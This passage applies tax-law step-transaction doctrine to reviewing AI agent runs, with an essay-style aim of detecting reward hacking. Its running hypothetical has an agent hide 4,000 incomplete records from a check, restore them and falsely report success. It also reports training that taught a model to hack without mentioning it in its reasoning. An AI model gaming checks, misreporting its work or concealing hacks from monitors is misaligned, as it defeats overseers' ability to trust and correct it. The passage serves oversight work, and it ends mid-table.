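A reviewer who knows what a task was for still has to show that the steps of a run form one series. British judges ask whether a series was "pre-ordained", meaning that it was planned in advance and there was no practical likelihood that the later steps would not follow. Pre-ordination was easy to show in *Ramsay*, because the promoters had written the series down and sold it. The House of Lords worked out how much planning is enough in three later cases. The sellers in *Furniss v Dawson* had a buyer waiting when they brought in an extra company, while those in *Craven v White* did not yet know whether they had a buyer. In *Scottish Provident*, the parties had deliberately left a small chance that their plan would fail.

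### The Dawson family's sale

Fordham and Burton Ltd and Kirkby Garments Ltd were family businesses. George Dawson, his wife and his two sons held every ordinary share in both. The Court of Appeal's *Furniss v Dawson; Murdoch v Dawson* (1983) gives the history. In September 1971 the family agreed the main details of a sale to an outside buyer, Wood Bastow Holdings Ltd, though neither side had made a binding commitment. Dawson, who had done the negotiating, then asked solicitors how to carry out the sale to the best advantage. After taking their advice, the family decided to put a new investment company in the Isle of Man between themselves and Wood Bastow. The whole operation took five days in December:

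1. On 16 December the new company, Greenjacket Investments Ltd, came into existence with a share capital of £1,550.
2. On 17 December its directors held their first meeting, with two agreements in front of them. They entered into the first, under which Greenjacket would take over the family's shares and pay for them with 151,500 of its own shares, valued at £1 each. They approved the other, under which Greenjacket would sell the family companies to Wood Bastow for £151,500, and authorised a director, Mr Moroney, to sign it if the negotiations succeeded.
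3. On 20 December the family companies reorganised their share capital, which was meant to save stamp duty, and Moroney collected the share certificates. Greenjacket's other directors were on the telephone from the Isle of Man, and the company issued its shares to the family. Moroney then signed the sale to Wood Bastow.

Wood Bastow paid £155,000. Outside preference shareholders received £3,500, and Greenjacket received the rest, which it recorded in its accounts as an investment.

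The Dawsons used Greenjacket to postpone capital gains tax. Under the Finance Act 1965, shareholders were not treated as disposing of their shares if they exchanged them for shares in a company that gained control of their company through the exchange. The new shares were treated as if the owner had held them all along. The Dawsons would therefore owe tax on their gain only when they sold their Greenjacket shares, which they could put off for as long as they liked. Greenjacket had no significant gain either, because it had bought and sold at the same price.

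The Revenue taxed the family as if they had sold directly to Wood Bastow. It lost before the Special Commissioners, the High Court and the Court of Appeal, but the House of Lords unanimously ruled in its favour on 9 February 1984.

### Why the lasting effects of the middle step did not save it

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Oliver thought the series was "perfectly straightforward and sensible" and familiar to any company lawyer. He applied the Act to each step in turn and found that the exchange of shares met the conditions for postponing tax, and that Greenjacket, not the family, made the later sale.

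The lower courts had a respectable reason for treating the case differently from *Ramsay*, where the money had gone round in a circle and the scheme had left nothing behind. When the Dawsons' scheme was over, Greenjacket still existed and owned £151,500, and the family owned shares in Greenjacket instead of cash. The High Court judge called these "enduring legal consequences". The lower courts thought that *Ramsay* applied to steps that cancelled one another out, and that a court had to respect a step that was real and lasting.

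In the House of Lords' *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984), Lord Fraser agreed that the scheme did not cancel itself out but said this did not matter. He read *Ramsay* to mean that the tax on a pre-ordained series generally depends on the result of the whole series, whether or not that result is zero. He treated the exchange and the sale together as the relevant transaction, which was a disposal of the family's shares to Wood Bastow for cash. Lord Roskill criticised the judges below for having "looked back to 1936 and not forward from 1982". He also pointed out that the Duke of Westminster's arrangement with his staff had been a single transaction.

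Lord Brightman gave the main speech. A published summary, *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v Dawson*, quotes the two conditions he laid down:

1. There must be a pre-ordained series of transactions, which may or may not also achieve a legitimate commercial end.
2. The series must contain inserted steps that have no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax.

If both conditions hold, the court disregards the inserted steps and looks at the end result. Lord Brightman added that he meant steps with no business purpose, as opposed to "no business effect". That distinction defeats the lower courts' argument, because the effects of using Greenjacket, which received the money and went on holding it, do not explain why the family used Greenjacket. *Westmoreland* shows that courts do not always disregard a step without a commercial purpose, but judges still have to decide whether there was a series.

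The evidence that the Dawsons' series was pre-ordained came mostly from documents. When Greenjacket's directors agreed to the exchange, no contract obliged the company to sell, which would matter a great deal under the American binding commitment test. But both agreements were presented at the same meeting, at matching prices, and Lord Justice Oliver himself wrote that by then there was no real doubt about the sale. Lord Wilberforce had said in *Ramsay* that a tribunal may find the relevant transaction in the documents or in the parties' "manifested intentions", so it does not have to discover what anyone privately thought.

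An agent's inserted step can also have a real, lasting result. Suppose the agent in the database example created a permanent archive with a useful index while the 4,000 incomplete records were out of the way. The company might keep the index, but its usefulness would not show that the agent had moved the records for any reason except to pass the check.

### A sale that might not have happened

The Dawsons' steps happened so close together that nobody had to ask how certain a later step must be. The House of Lords considered that question in *Craven (Inspector of Taxes) Appellant and White (Stephen) Respondent*, which it decided on 21 July 1988 together with other appeals. In one of these, a property developer had split the ownership of some land before a sale that was then postponed.

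Stephen and Brian White owned shares in a company, Q Ltd. According to the case summary *Craven (IOT) v White (Stephen); Inland Revenue Commissioners v Bowater Property Developments*, they began talks in early 1976 about merging it with C Ltd, and took steps to set up an Isle of Man company to hold their shares if the merger went ahead. Later that year they heard that J Ltd might buy Q Ltd, and the merger talks stopped. When the sale began to look doubtful, the Whites went back to C Ltd and formed the Isle of Man company, M Ltd. J Ltd then returned, and the Whites exchanged their Q Ltd shares for shares in M Ltd. After further negotiations, M Ltd sold Q Ltd to J Ltd.

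On a diagram, this is the Dawsons' scheme. The owners exchange their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which sells to an outsider for cash. Yet the Revenue lost by three votes to two. The majority held that a court could join the steps only if:

1. when the parties took the middle step, they had already pre-ordained the series to produce a given result;
2. the series had no purpose other than reducing tax;
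3. at that time there was no practical likelihood that the planned events would not happen in the planned order, so that nobody seriously thought of the middle step as having an independent life;
4. the planned events did happen.

The purpose requirement has to apply to the inserted step, because Lord Brightman expressly allowed the composite transaction to have a commercial purpose. Selling a company for cash is an ordinary purpose of that kind.

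The Whites' case depended on how certain the later sale was at the time of the exchange. Lord Oliver said that "pre-ordained" had to mean more than "planned or thought out in advance" and required some certainty about the end result and control over it. The parties need not have settled every term, but they must have agreed the principal terms to the point where, in practice, the transaction was going to take place. It is not enough that the eventual sale is the kind they had in mind. According to another summary, *Craven v White*, Lord Oliver said that at the time of the intermediate transfers nobody could have predicted with any certainty where the property would end up, on what terms, or whether a further transfer would happen at all.

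Lord Oliver's reason was partly logical. To tax the Whites, the Revenue had to argue that they had made one disposal, to J Ltd, and that the transfer to M Ltd was not a separate disposal. He did not see how anyone could describe the events as one identifiable disposal if neither the buyer nor the terms were known when the shares went to M Ltd.

Lords Templeman and Goff dissented, and there are good arguments for the result they preferred. A holding company in the Isle of Man postpones the owners' tax whoever buys their business, so the owners can have a complete tax reason for forming one before there is any buyer. The majority's test also favours owners who prepare early, since it catches one who inserts the extra company the day before signing but not one who does so during shaky negotiations, although both end up in the same position. The majority's answer is still probably better for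 a tax on disposals, because the authorities have to be able to identify the disposal and its date. M Ltd also had another possible use, in the merger with C Ltd.

### Uncertainty added on purpose

If a series counts as one transaction only when its completion is practically certain, the obvious defence is to make completion slightly uncertain. The Scottish Provident Institution (SPI), an insurer, relied on this defence in a case about options on government bonds (gilts).

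Companies paid no tax on profits from selling options on gilts, but the rules were about to change so that profits would be taxable and losses would earn relief. SPI therefore wanted a profit before the change and a matching loss after it. According to Taxation's *Tax avoidance* (2004), SPI sold Citibank the right to buy £100 million of five-year gilts at 70, and bought from Citibank the right to buy the same amount at 90. The gilts were then priced at 100. The right to buy at 70 was worth much more, so Citibank paid SPI a net £20 million, tax-free.

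After the change, both sides would exercise their options. What SPI then owed depended on the price of the gilts, as the arithmetic on Taxation's figures shows (all sums are in millions of pounds):

| Price at exercise | SPI loses on the option at 70 | SPI gains on the option at 90 | Net loss on exercise | Left from the £20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 95 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
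| 90 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 85 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

At a price of 90 or above, SPI would give back what it had received and have a £20 million loss to set against its taxable income. Below 90, it would not use its own option and would profit at Citibank's expense. SPI argued that there was a small but not insignificant chance of this, so the two options were separate transactions that might well have had different outcomes.

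The House of Lords disagreed. The parties had chosen the price of 90 to create that chance, with no commercial justification. In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution*, Lord Nicholls explained that the *Ramsay* approach would lose its value if parties could defeat it by including "a commercially irrelevant contingency". A court should consider the scheme "as it was intended to operate" and ignore the possibility that it might not go to plan. Citibank had in any case covered its risk through a collateral agreement.

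The decision can be reconciled with *Craven v White* because the uncertainty in the two cases had different sources. J Ltd really might have walked away, and the Whites would gladly have removed that risk if they could. SPI and Citibank could have removed theirs by choosing a different number. A small risk of failure that the planners created and accepted is part of the plan.

A long gap between steps does not break a series either. *Composite transaction fails* (Craggs, 2012) describes the case of a Mr Schofield, who had a gain of £10,726,438 and bought a scheme of four options with a private bank, staggered over four years. His lawyers argued that each option was a separate asset. The Court of Appeal saw a series of linked transactions "with a guaranteed outcome" and found no real difference from *Ramsay*. Craggs, a tax lawyer, notes that Schofield had little chance once the First-tier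 Tribunal had found on the evidence that the options were inextricably linked. Whether a series was pre-ordained is largely a question of fact, which appeal judges are slow to reopen.

### Evidence of a plan in an agent's run

What carries over most readily from these cases to agents is Lord Oliver's point about timing. A reviewer needs evidence that the later steps were settled when the agent took the middle one. In the database run, the middle step is moving the 4,000 records into the archive, and the record of the run might contain several kinds of evidence from before that moment:

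- The agent's written reasoning may state that the check ignores archived records and that it will put them back afterwards.
- Many agents keep a task list. An entry to restore the records, written before the agent has archived anything, shows that it never meant to leave them there.
- The agent may have sent a message asking a second agent to restore the records once the check has finished.
- It may have prepared for a later step. A script that restores the records as soon as the check passes makes sense only if the agent expects to pass the check while they are away. An ordinary backup proves nothing, since a careful engineer makes one before moving anything.

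The task list, the message and the script are better evidence than the written reasoning because they help carry out the plan. If the agent leaves the restoration off its list, it may forget to do it, and if it misleads the second agent about the timing, the records come back too early. Written reasoning can also help an agent work something out, but an agent can often do without it, or write something that has little to do with what it does next.

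A reviewer of an agent also has an advantage over a tax inspector. If the system around the agent logs every action as it happens, and the agent cannot edit the log, the reviewer can be certain of the order of events. A task list that the agent rewrote after the check passed shows how it later described its work, but is much weaker evidence of what it had decided when it archived the records.

### Why written reasoning is weak proof

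A model's written reasoning can contain an outright statement of the plan, which makes it the most tempting evidence, but it is reliable only if nothing has taught the model to leave such statements out. Google found that training can teach this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

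A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Only giving up the shortcut loses the reward it was earning, so training that pushes the model towards higher scores will tend to make it keep using the shortcut without mentioning it, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to hide.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26 per cent more frequent in the model's solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever set the score, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant,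 which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The problem had probably grown by about a quarter, but someone who had watched only the reasoning would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, a rough calculation suggests that silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2), while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth.

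This was one small run, and Google did not use it in any production model. It also concerned shortcuts in general, and a shortcut that takes a single action needs no plan. An agent might find it harder to carry out a scheme of many steps without mentioning it in its reasoning, because it has to keep track of where it is. This is a guess, and it will probably become less accurate as models improve. Cheng also reports that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the CoTControl test did not yet exist.

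At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so a reviewer should keep reading the reasoning. If the agent states a plan and then carries it out, that is strong evidence of a pre-ordained series. If it does not carry the plan out, it may have considered the idea and dropped it. The absence of any stated plan is weak evidence that there was none, and weaker still if the developer has ever penalised the model for what it wrote.

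How reviewers use the reasoning also affects how long it stays useful. If a reviewer finds a plan there and the developer lowers the run's reward as a result, the developer is doing deliberately what Google did by accident. Dragan and Popa cited that accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. When a verdict will be used in training, it seems safer to base it on the agent's actions and their results, and to use the reasoning only to decide which runs to examine more closely.

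### Agents that plan again at every step

Some agents work without an overall plan. They choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, and any early task list may be out of date within minutes.

Suppose the agent archives the 4,000 records so that it can repair them without disturbing the live database. It then discovers that the missing addresses are not available anywhere. It runs the check to see the current state of the database, and the check passes. It puts the records back and reports success. The actions are the same as in the original example, but when the agent archived the records, nobody could have predicted how the run would end. *Craven v White* suits this run, and under its standard the reviewer should not join the archiving to the later steps. The reviewer can still condemn the report of success on its own, because the agent knew when it made the report that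 it had repaired nothing.

An agent may also replan at every step and reach the same result each time. Training may have given it a strong tendency to archive, check and restore whenever it meets a check of this kind, without it ever representing the three actions as a plan. Lord Oliver's test can still cover this case, because it depends on how likely the later steps were when the parties took the middle one, and a reviewer can measure that likelihood.

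A reviewer who has a saved copy of the agent's files and conversation from just after the archiving can restart the agent from that point many times and count how often it goes on to run the check and restore the records unrepaired. The Whites' case allowed no such test, because nobody could rerun the events of 1976 to see whether J Ltd would buy the company again. If c is the chance that the agent does something else, the probability that all n reruns end with the records restored unrepaired is (1 − c)ⁿ. For 60 reruns and a c of 5 per cent, this is about 4.6 per cent. So if all 60 reruns end that way, c is probably below 5 per cent, which seems close enough to "no practical likelihood". If only 20 of them do, the series was not pre-ordained, whatever happened in the run under review.

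Sixty reruns of a long task are expensive, and they cannot be faithful if the agent was dealing with people or live websites. A high count also does not prove that anything was wrong, since an honest engineer who moves records aside for repair will nearly always put them back. The reruns can show only that the later steps were bound to follow. Lord Brightman's other condition, that the inserted step had no proper purpose of its own, needs separate proof.

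*Furniss v Dawson* is the natural standard when the agent settled the principal steps beforehand and then carried them out. A task list or a prepared script might show this. It is enough that the agent had decided which records to move, which check to pass and what to do afterwards. It need not have chosen every command in advance, just as Lord Oliver did not require every term of a sale to be settled in advance.

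*Scottish Provident* is the case to follow when the agent's plan contains a condition that makes no practical difference. For example, an agent might write that it will repair the records properly if the check still fails, even though it already knows that the check ignores the archive. Or it might ask for approval from a second agent that approves everything. A reviewer should ignore such conditions and consider the plan as it was meant to work. Asking the customer, who may well say no, creates a real contingency, and an agent that waits for the answer has not pre-ordained the steps that follow.

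### Reading a plan into events afterwards

A reviewer normally sees a run after it has finished, and knowing the outcome makes the earlier steps look like preparation for it. In *Craven v White*, the Whites' shares went to an Isle of Man company and then to a buyer. Anyone who knew only about those transfers would have assumed a plan like the Dawsons'. The case was different because talks were abandoned and revived over months, which a list of the transfers would not show.

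The risk is greater when a reviewer searches many runs for a suspicious pattern. Suppose that 10 runs in 1,000 contain a real scheme to move records out of the way of a check, and that a search for records that leave and come back flags 9 of them. Suppose the search also flags 5 per cent of the 990 honest runs, because honest agents sometimes move records too. It will then flag about 58 runs, of which only 9, or roughly 15 per cent, are schemes. The pattern is a reason to look further, but it falls far short of proving a plan.

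Because certainty counts at the time of the middle step, the reviewer can guard against hindsight by cutting the record off just after that step and asking someone who has not seen the rest, or a monitoring model, what the agent is likely to do next. If the reader predicts from the task list and the restoration script that the agent will pass the check and put the records back untouched, the evidence of a plan was there at the time. If the reader expects the agent to start looking up addresses, the reviewer has probably inferred the plan from how the run ended. The reader should also see some honest runs cut off at similar points, because someone who sees only suspicious runs will soon learn to predict a scheme every time.

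## Testing which steps depend on one another

A plan for a long task usually contains steps that have little to do with one another. Suppose the agent in the database example had planned from the start to correct some misspelt street names as well as to hide the incomplete records from the check. The spelling corrections would have been just as useful if the agent had never touched the archive. A reviewer who joins everything the agent planned would treat that honest work as part of the scheme, so the reviewer also has to find out which steps depended on one another.

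American courts use three tests to decide whether to treat a series of steps as one transaction. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987), Judge Simpson observed that none of them had been universally accepted. He ranked the binding commitment test as the narrowest, followed by the mutual interdependence test and then the end-result test, which joins the most series.

### A duty to take the later steps

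The binding commitment test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone and Telegraph had moved its business in Oregon, Washington and Idaho into a new company, Northwest. In September 1961 it gave its shareholders rights to buy about 57 per cent of Northwest at $16 a share. In June 1963 it offered them the other 43 per cent in much the same way. The Gordons used their rights in 1961 to buy 256 shares, then trading at about $26 each, so they gained roughly $2,560.

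A discount like this normally counts as a dividend, but the law made an exception for a company that splits in two. To qualify, Pacific had to distribute at least 80 per cent of its Northwest shares. The 1961 offer alone did not reach that threshold, so the Gordons wanted the court to count the 1963 offer with it.

The Supreme Court refused to treat the 1961 offer as the first step of a larger transaction. Pacific had told its shareholders in 1961 that it expected to offer the rest within about three years, but had not promised to sell any particular amount at any particular time or price. Justice Harlan held that a court can treat a transaction as a first step only if there is "a binding commitment to take the later steps". He reasoned that Americans pay income tax year by year, and if the tax on the 1961 offer depended on what Pacific chose to do later, nobody could have worked out what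 the Gordons owed for 1961.

Under this test a court can read the contracts instead of guessing at anyone's intentions, so people can plan with confidence. But they can also leave the commitment out of the contracts they write. In *Heintz*, a 1955 case that Judge Simpson described, the owners of an arms manufacturer accepted part of their price in shares after the buyers' representatives promised to have those shares sold to the public soon after the merger. The 35-page written agreement did not mention the promise, but the court joined the steps anyway. In *King Enterprises* (1969), another court said the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it covered only people who were legally bound.

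Courts now seldom apply the test and, according to The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021), use it only when a substantial period separates the steps. That fits Justice Harlan's reason, which is weak when the steps all happen within a few weeks.

An agent rarely has a duty to take its next step. The nearest equivalent is a script that archives the records, runs the check and restores the records without giving the agent another chance to decide. This is a poor test for a reviewer to rely on, because an agent could escape it by entering the same three commands one at a time.

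### Steps that would be fruitless alone

Under the mutual interdependence test, a court asks whether the legal relations that one step created would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series". The wording comes from a 1938 essay by Randolph Paul and Philip Zimet. The leading cases are *American Bantam Car* (1948) and *Redding* (1980). In *American Bantam Car* the court treated the steps as separate even though the parties had planned to dispose of the controlling shares, so a plan alone does not satisfy the test.

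In *Kuper*, a 1976 case that The Tax Adviser describes, the steps did meet the test. The shareholders of a property company put all its shares into a car dealership they also owned, and on the same day the dealership put cash into the property company. The next day, the dealership gave the property company's shares to one shareholder in exchange for his third of the dealership. The court thought it unlikely that anyone would have taken one of these steps without expecting the others, and taxed the series as an exchange of shares between the shareholders.

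The test works without a contract or a written plan, because a court can compare the series with what people ordinarily do in business and ask whether each step would make sense there. It is still partly subjective, because a court can't decide whether a step was fruitless without some idea of what the participants wanted from it. Judge Simpson called it a variation of the end-result test for this reason. Planners can also prepare for the test by giving each transaction its own business purpose, as The Tax Adviser recommends, and a modest purpose may be easy to find.

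### A result intended from the start

Under the end-result test, which comes from *King Enterprises*, a court joins steps if they were really parts of a single transaction "intended from the outset" to reach the ultimate result. In *King Enterprises*, shareholders had transferred their company to another in return for shares, cash and notes, and the two companies had then merged. The court treated the transfer and the merger as one tax-free reorganisation, which made the cash and notes a dividend instead of the proceeds of a sale. *Attacking Tax Shelters* (Grossberg, 2018) cites it as a case in which the taxpayer, rather than the tax authority, asked the court to join the steps.

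This test is the hardest to avoid by careful drafting, and it makes tax harder to predict, because a court has to decide what people intended. Read literally, it would join the steps of every business deal carried out in stages. Courts have therefore asked for something more than a general aim, for example an understanding between the parties or, where one person owns the company and could easily change course, a "firm and fixed plan". In *Weikel* (1986) the Tax Court refused to join an owner's formation of a company to his later exchange of it for a buyer's shares, because he was still negotiating when he formed it. The House of Lords decided *Craven v White* (1988) for much the same reason.

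Even a court that treats the steps as one transaction may consider how the parties reached the result. The Tax Adviser's *Characterizing multistep transactions* (2020) compares two rulings by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In both, one company acquired another for shares and cash and then absorbed it, and the final economic and legal outcome was the same. The IRS treated the series as a tax-free merger when the acquired company merged into its new parent, but as a taxable purchase when it was liquidated into the parent.

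The end-result test is too broad for agents. Nearly everything an agent does in a run is meant to finish the task, so the test would treat the spelling corrections and the archiving as one transaction. The mutual interdependence test suits agents better because a reviewer can use it to separate steps that needed one another from steps that only served the same task.

### Two sales of restaurants to McDonald's

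Two groups of restaurant owners made very similar deals with McDonald's in the 1970s, and courts reached opposite results. The law let owners postpone tax if they exchanged their company for shares in the buyer, because they were considered to have kept their investment and only changed its form. Courts also required "continuity of interest", meaning the owners had to keep a substantial stake. Owners who took shares only to sell them had in effect sold their company for cash. Each case therefore depended on whether the exchange and the later sale of the shares were one transaction.

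| | Garb-Stern group | Penrod family |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of restaurants for shares | 1 April 1973 | 15 May 1975 |
| McDonald's shares received | 361,235 | 106,464 |
| Duty to sell the shares | none | none |
| Sale of the shares | October 1973 | 12 January 1976 |
| Part sold | virtually all | about 90 per cent |
| Price per share at sale | over $71 | about $60 |
| Who wanted the steps joined | McDonald's subsidiaries | the IRS |
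| Outcome | joined | kept apart |

Both groups received unregistered shares, which they could not readily sell to the public until McDonald's registered them with the securities regulator. Both agreements gave the owners rights to have the shares registered.

In the first deal described in the Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R* (1982), the Garb-Stern group wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in shares for accounting reasons. They compromised on shares that the group could sell through a registration planned for June 1973. In mid-June a negative report cut the price from $60 to $52, and McDonald's postponed the registration. The group sold in October, once the price had recovered.

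McDonald's treated the deal as a purchase, which let the 27 subsidiaries that received the restaurants calculate depreciation on the higher purchase price. The IRS said the deal was a tax-free reorganisation and claimed another $566,403. In *McDonald's of Zion, 432, Ill., Inc. v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court found that the group had intended from the start to sell nearly all its shares. But it treated the exchange and the sale as separate steps because no contract obliged the group to sell.

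The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision. It said the Tax Court had claimed to apply the interdependence test but had really required a binding commitment. The Seventh Circuit said the proper question was whether the merger would have taken place without the guarantees that the group could sell its shares, and it answered "certainly no".

The Penrods owned 16 restaurants in South Florida, and Jack Penrod negotiated for the family. McDonald's proposed the deal and offered shares, and Jack never asked for cash. The family's lawyer negotiated registration rights because he always did so for clients in this position. The Penrods could have demanded registration from mid-August 1975, when the shares were at about $44, but they did nothing until 11 November, when the price was $58.

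The IRS had a good argument that Jack had meant to sell all along. He had been planning a rival chain, Wuv's, since 1974, and he signed its incorporation papers the day after the exchange. Selling the shares was an obvious way to fund the new restaurants. But Jack had calculated that he needed no more than $1.5 million for Wuv's, and in October he arranged to borrow $2 million. His representative told the bank that he would sell some shares to pay debts and tax and keep about $2 million worth as security. The U.S. Tax Court concluded that he had intended to keep the shares when he acquired them, and that the steps met neither the interdependence test nor the end-result test.

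The finding on intent changed the outcome because it bore on how much the exchange was worth to the owners without the sale. The Garb-Stern group had no use for shares it could not sell. The court found that Jack Penrod was content to own part of McDonald's while running Wuv's. If he had refused to exchange his restaurants without a quick way to sell the shares, his case would have looked much like the Garb-Stern group's.

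*Penrod* seems the less secure of the two decisions. The family's silence in August could mean that they intended to keep the shares, but it could equally mean that they were waiting for a better price, and the court admitted that it did not know the reason. The letter to the bank is better evidence, since Jack sent it before any dispute and the bank was going to rely on it. Later regulations effectively overruled both decisions on continuity of interest, but the judges' reasoning about whether the steps depended on one another does not rely on that rule.

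### Order, timing and one-way dependence

In the Ninth Circuit's *Linton v. United States* (2011), the tax depended on which of two steps came first. William and Stacy Linton put land, cash and securities into a family company and gave 90 per cent of it to trusts for their children. The parents kept control of the company, so they valued the interests they gave away at roughly half the value of the underlying assets. They owed gift tax on that lower value if the company already held the assets when they made the gift. If they gave away the interests first and added the assets afterwards, they had indirectly given away the assets themselves and owed tax on their full value.

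The Lintons signed the papers on 22 January 2003 but left the gift documents undated. Their lawyer later filled in 22 January, but then testified that the right date was 31 January. The Ninth Circuit could not establish the order of the steps and sent that question back to the lower court.

The government also argued that the court should join the steps even if the Lintons had taken them in the right order, but the Ninth Circuit rejected this under all three tests. Putting assets into a company is ordinary and makes sense even without a later gift, so that step was not fruitless on its own. The end result was that the children's trusts owned interests in a company, which was what the Lintons said they had given. The binding commitment test did not apply because the steps were at most a few months apart.

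The judges also explained that a gap between steps matters because the assets could rise or fall in value while the company held them and the parents still owned the company. That risk made the funding and the gift separate events. In an earlier case, the Tax Court had accepted a gap of 11 days for volatile shares but said that it might take a different view of a steadier investment. What could have happened during the gap therefore matters more than how long it lasted. If the agent in the database example had left the records in the archive for a week while staff worked without them, the archiving would have had consequences of its own. Archiving them for the few seconds it takes to run a check probably has no such consequences.

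In *Klauer v. Comm'r* (2010), the U.S. Tax Court refused to treat a series of land sales as one transaction, even though the parties had completed all of them. Klauer Manufacturing, a family company, owned 2,581 acres near Taos, New Mexico. In January 2001 it gave a conservation charity, the Trust for Public Land, options to buy the land in three parcels over three years, for $4 million, $5 million and $5.5 million. The company believed the land was worth $20 million or more, and each year it claimed a charitable deduction for the difference between price and value. The IRS argued that the option agreement was a single binding sale that had fixed the land's value at its price.

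The charity depended on yearly funding from Congress that was not guaranteed, and it had no duty to buy anything. GiftLaw's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* explains that the court found neither a binding commitment nor interdependence and allowed the deductions.

The charity could buy the second parcel only after the first, and the third only after the second. But the earlier purchases did not depend on the later ones. The first was worth making even if no other followed, and the company had insisted that the first parcel lie on the outer edge of the land, so that the company would keep the interior if the charity stopped buying.

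When deciding whether to join two steps, it is more useful to ask whether the earlier step would have had any point without the later one than whether the later step depends on the earlier one. A later step in an agent's run nearly always uses something an earlier one produced, and some steps require another first, as when an agent has to open a file before editing it. If this one-way dependence were enough, a reviewer would join every run from beginning to end.

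### Finding where the series begins

A court that looks for an intention "from the outset" must identify when the series of steps began. The lower court in the Federal Circuit's *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023) got that starting point wrong. GSS Holdings owned a company that bought a note, a form of tradable debt, in 2006. The Bank of Nova Scotia agreed to buy the note at face value whenever the company asked. In 2007 an outside investor put money into an account that would absorb the first losses on the company's assets.

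On 29 December 2011 the bank's Irish subsidiary took over the investor's position. The next day the company made the bank buy the note, which had lost value, and paid the bank $24 million from the account to cover the loss. GSS claimed a tax deduction for the company's loss. The IRS treated the sale and the payment as one transaction, which made the loss one from a sale between related parties. The law doesn't allow a deduction for such a loss.

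The lower court agreed with the IRS. It judged the parties' intent by the December 2011 payment, because that payment had produced the deduction. The Federal Circuit held that this mixed up two doctrines. Under the economic substance doctrine, a court identifies the transaction that produced the tax benefit and asks whether it had any real economic content. Under the end-result test, a court must look at the whole series, decide when it began and ask what the parties intended then. GSS argued that the series began in 2006 and 2007, and the government argued for 2011. The Federal Circuit sent the case back without choosing between the dates.

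Judge Newman dissented because she thought the lower court had done what precedent required, since all these doctrines share the aim of taxing the substance of a transaction. The doctrines overlap, but the majority was right to worry about starting from the last step. People usually intend the immediate result of their actions, so a judge who asks whether the final payment was intended will nearly always find that it was.

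A reviewer who works backwards from a passed check runs the same risk. Suppose an agent archives old records every night to save space. After some weeks it notices that the check doesn't cover the archive, and it adds the 4,000 incomplete records to that night's batch. A series that begins with the nightly routine wasn't planned as a way to pass the check, but one that begins with the decision to add those records clearly was. The later starting point seems right because the routine would have made sense without the check. Interdependence can therefore help a reviewer decide where a series begins, as well as which steps it contains.

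### The case for replacing the three tests

The Seventh Circuit has more than once called these tests "notably abstruse", even for tax law. The Ninth Circuit stated that meeting any one of them is enough. If courts took that literally, the broadest test would decide most cases and the other two would hardly matter.

Grossberg would replace them with two objective tests. For transactions between independent parties, a court would apply a test based on the contract law of offer and acceptance. For related parties, such as relatives or a company and its subsidiary, it would look at the economic reality of what they did. He argues that this would make the doctrine clearer and more predictable while still protecting tax revenue. The division is attractive because independent parties have to bargain, so their agreements are good evidence of what each wanted, whereas related parties can sign whatever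 suits their common interest.

Almost everything in an agent's run falls on the related side of Grossberg's division. One agent takes all the steps or passes some to copies of itself, and an agreement between two copies is weak evidence. A customer's approval of a change is closer to a bargain with an outsider. The division is a useful warning about which documents to trust, but a reviewer would still have to ask which of the related steps achieved something on their own.

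### Multi-step reward hacking

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a training method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, defines such hacking in terms close to mutual interdependence. A model achieves a high return, meaning a high total reward, by following an undesired strategy over several steps, and at least two of those steps must be "jointly necessary but individually insufficient for the overall return". In one of the paper's simulated environments, for example, a model can block a camera and then score twice where it should have scored once.

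Like the Seventh Circuit, Farquhar and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened if part of the series were missing. But their definition includes "undesired" as a separate element. The interdependence test has no such element, so a court can join two steps even if both are legitimate.

They also define a step differently from a tax lawyer. For them, a step ends when the model receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could act on. A script that archives, checks and restores before it returns any output would therefore be one step, and the hack would be single-step. A reviewer can still describe and judge the three commands separately, which is probably better for testing dependence, because the company is no better off when the agent puts them in one file.

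Read literally, the definition is too broad. Suppose two unrelated tricks each earn a model one point. The model needs both to get two points, so together they would count as one multi-step hack. A court applying the interdependence test would treat them as separate, because neither trick would have been fruitless without the other.

### A simple measure of dependence

The measure proposed here closes that gap. It comes from neither the tax cases nor Farquhar and colleagues, although statisticians use the same calculation to find out whether two treatments interact. Take two steps, a and b, and keep the rest of the run the same. Let R(ab) be the score with both steps, R(a) and R(b) the scores with only one of them, and R(none) the score with neither. Then

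I = R(ab) − R(a) − R(b) + R(none).

If each step adds the same amount to the score whether or not the other is present, I is zero. For the two unrelated tricks, I = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A positive value means the steps together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

For the database run, suppose the company awards 60 points if the check passes and 40 if every record is in the live database at the end. Step a archives the records, step b restores them, and the check runs between the two.

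| Steps taken | Check | Live database at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | fails | complete set of records | 40 |
| Archive only | passes | 4,000 records missing | 60 |
| Restore only | fails | complete set of records | 40 |
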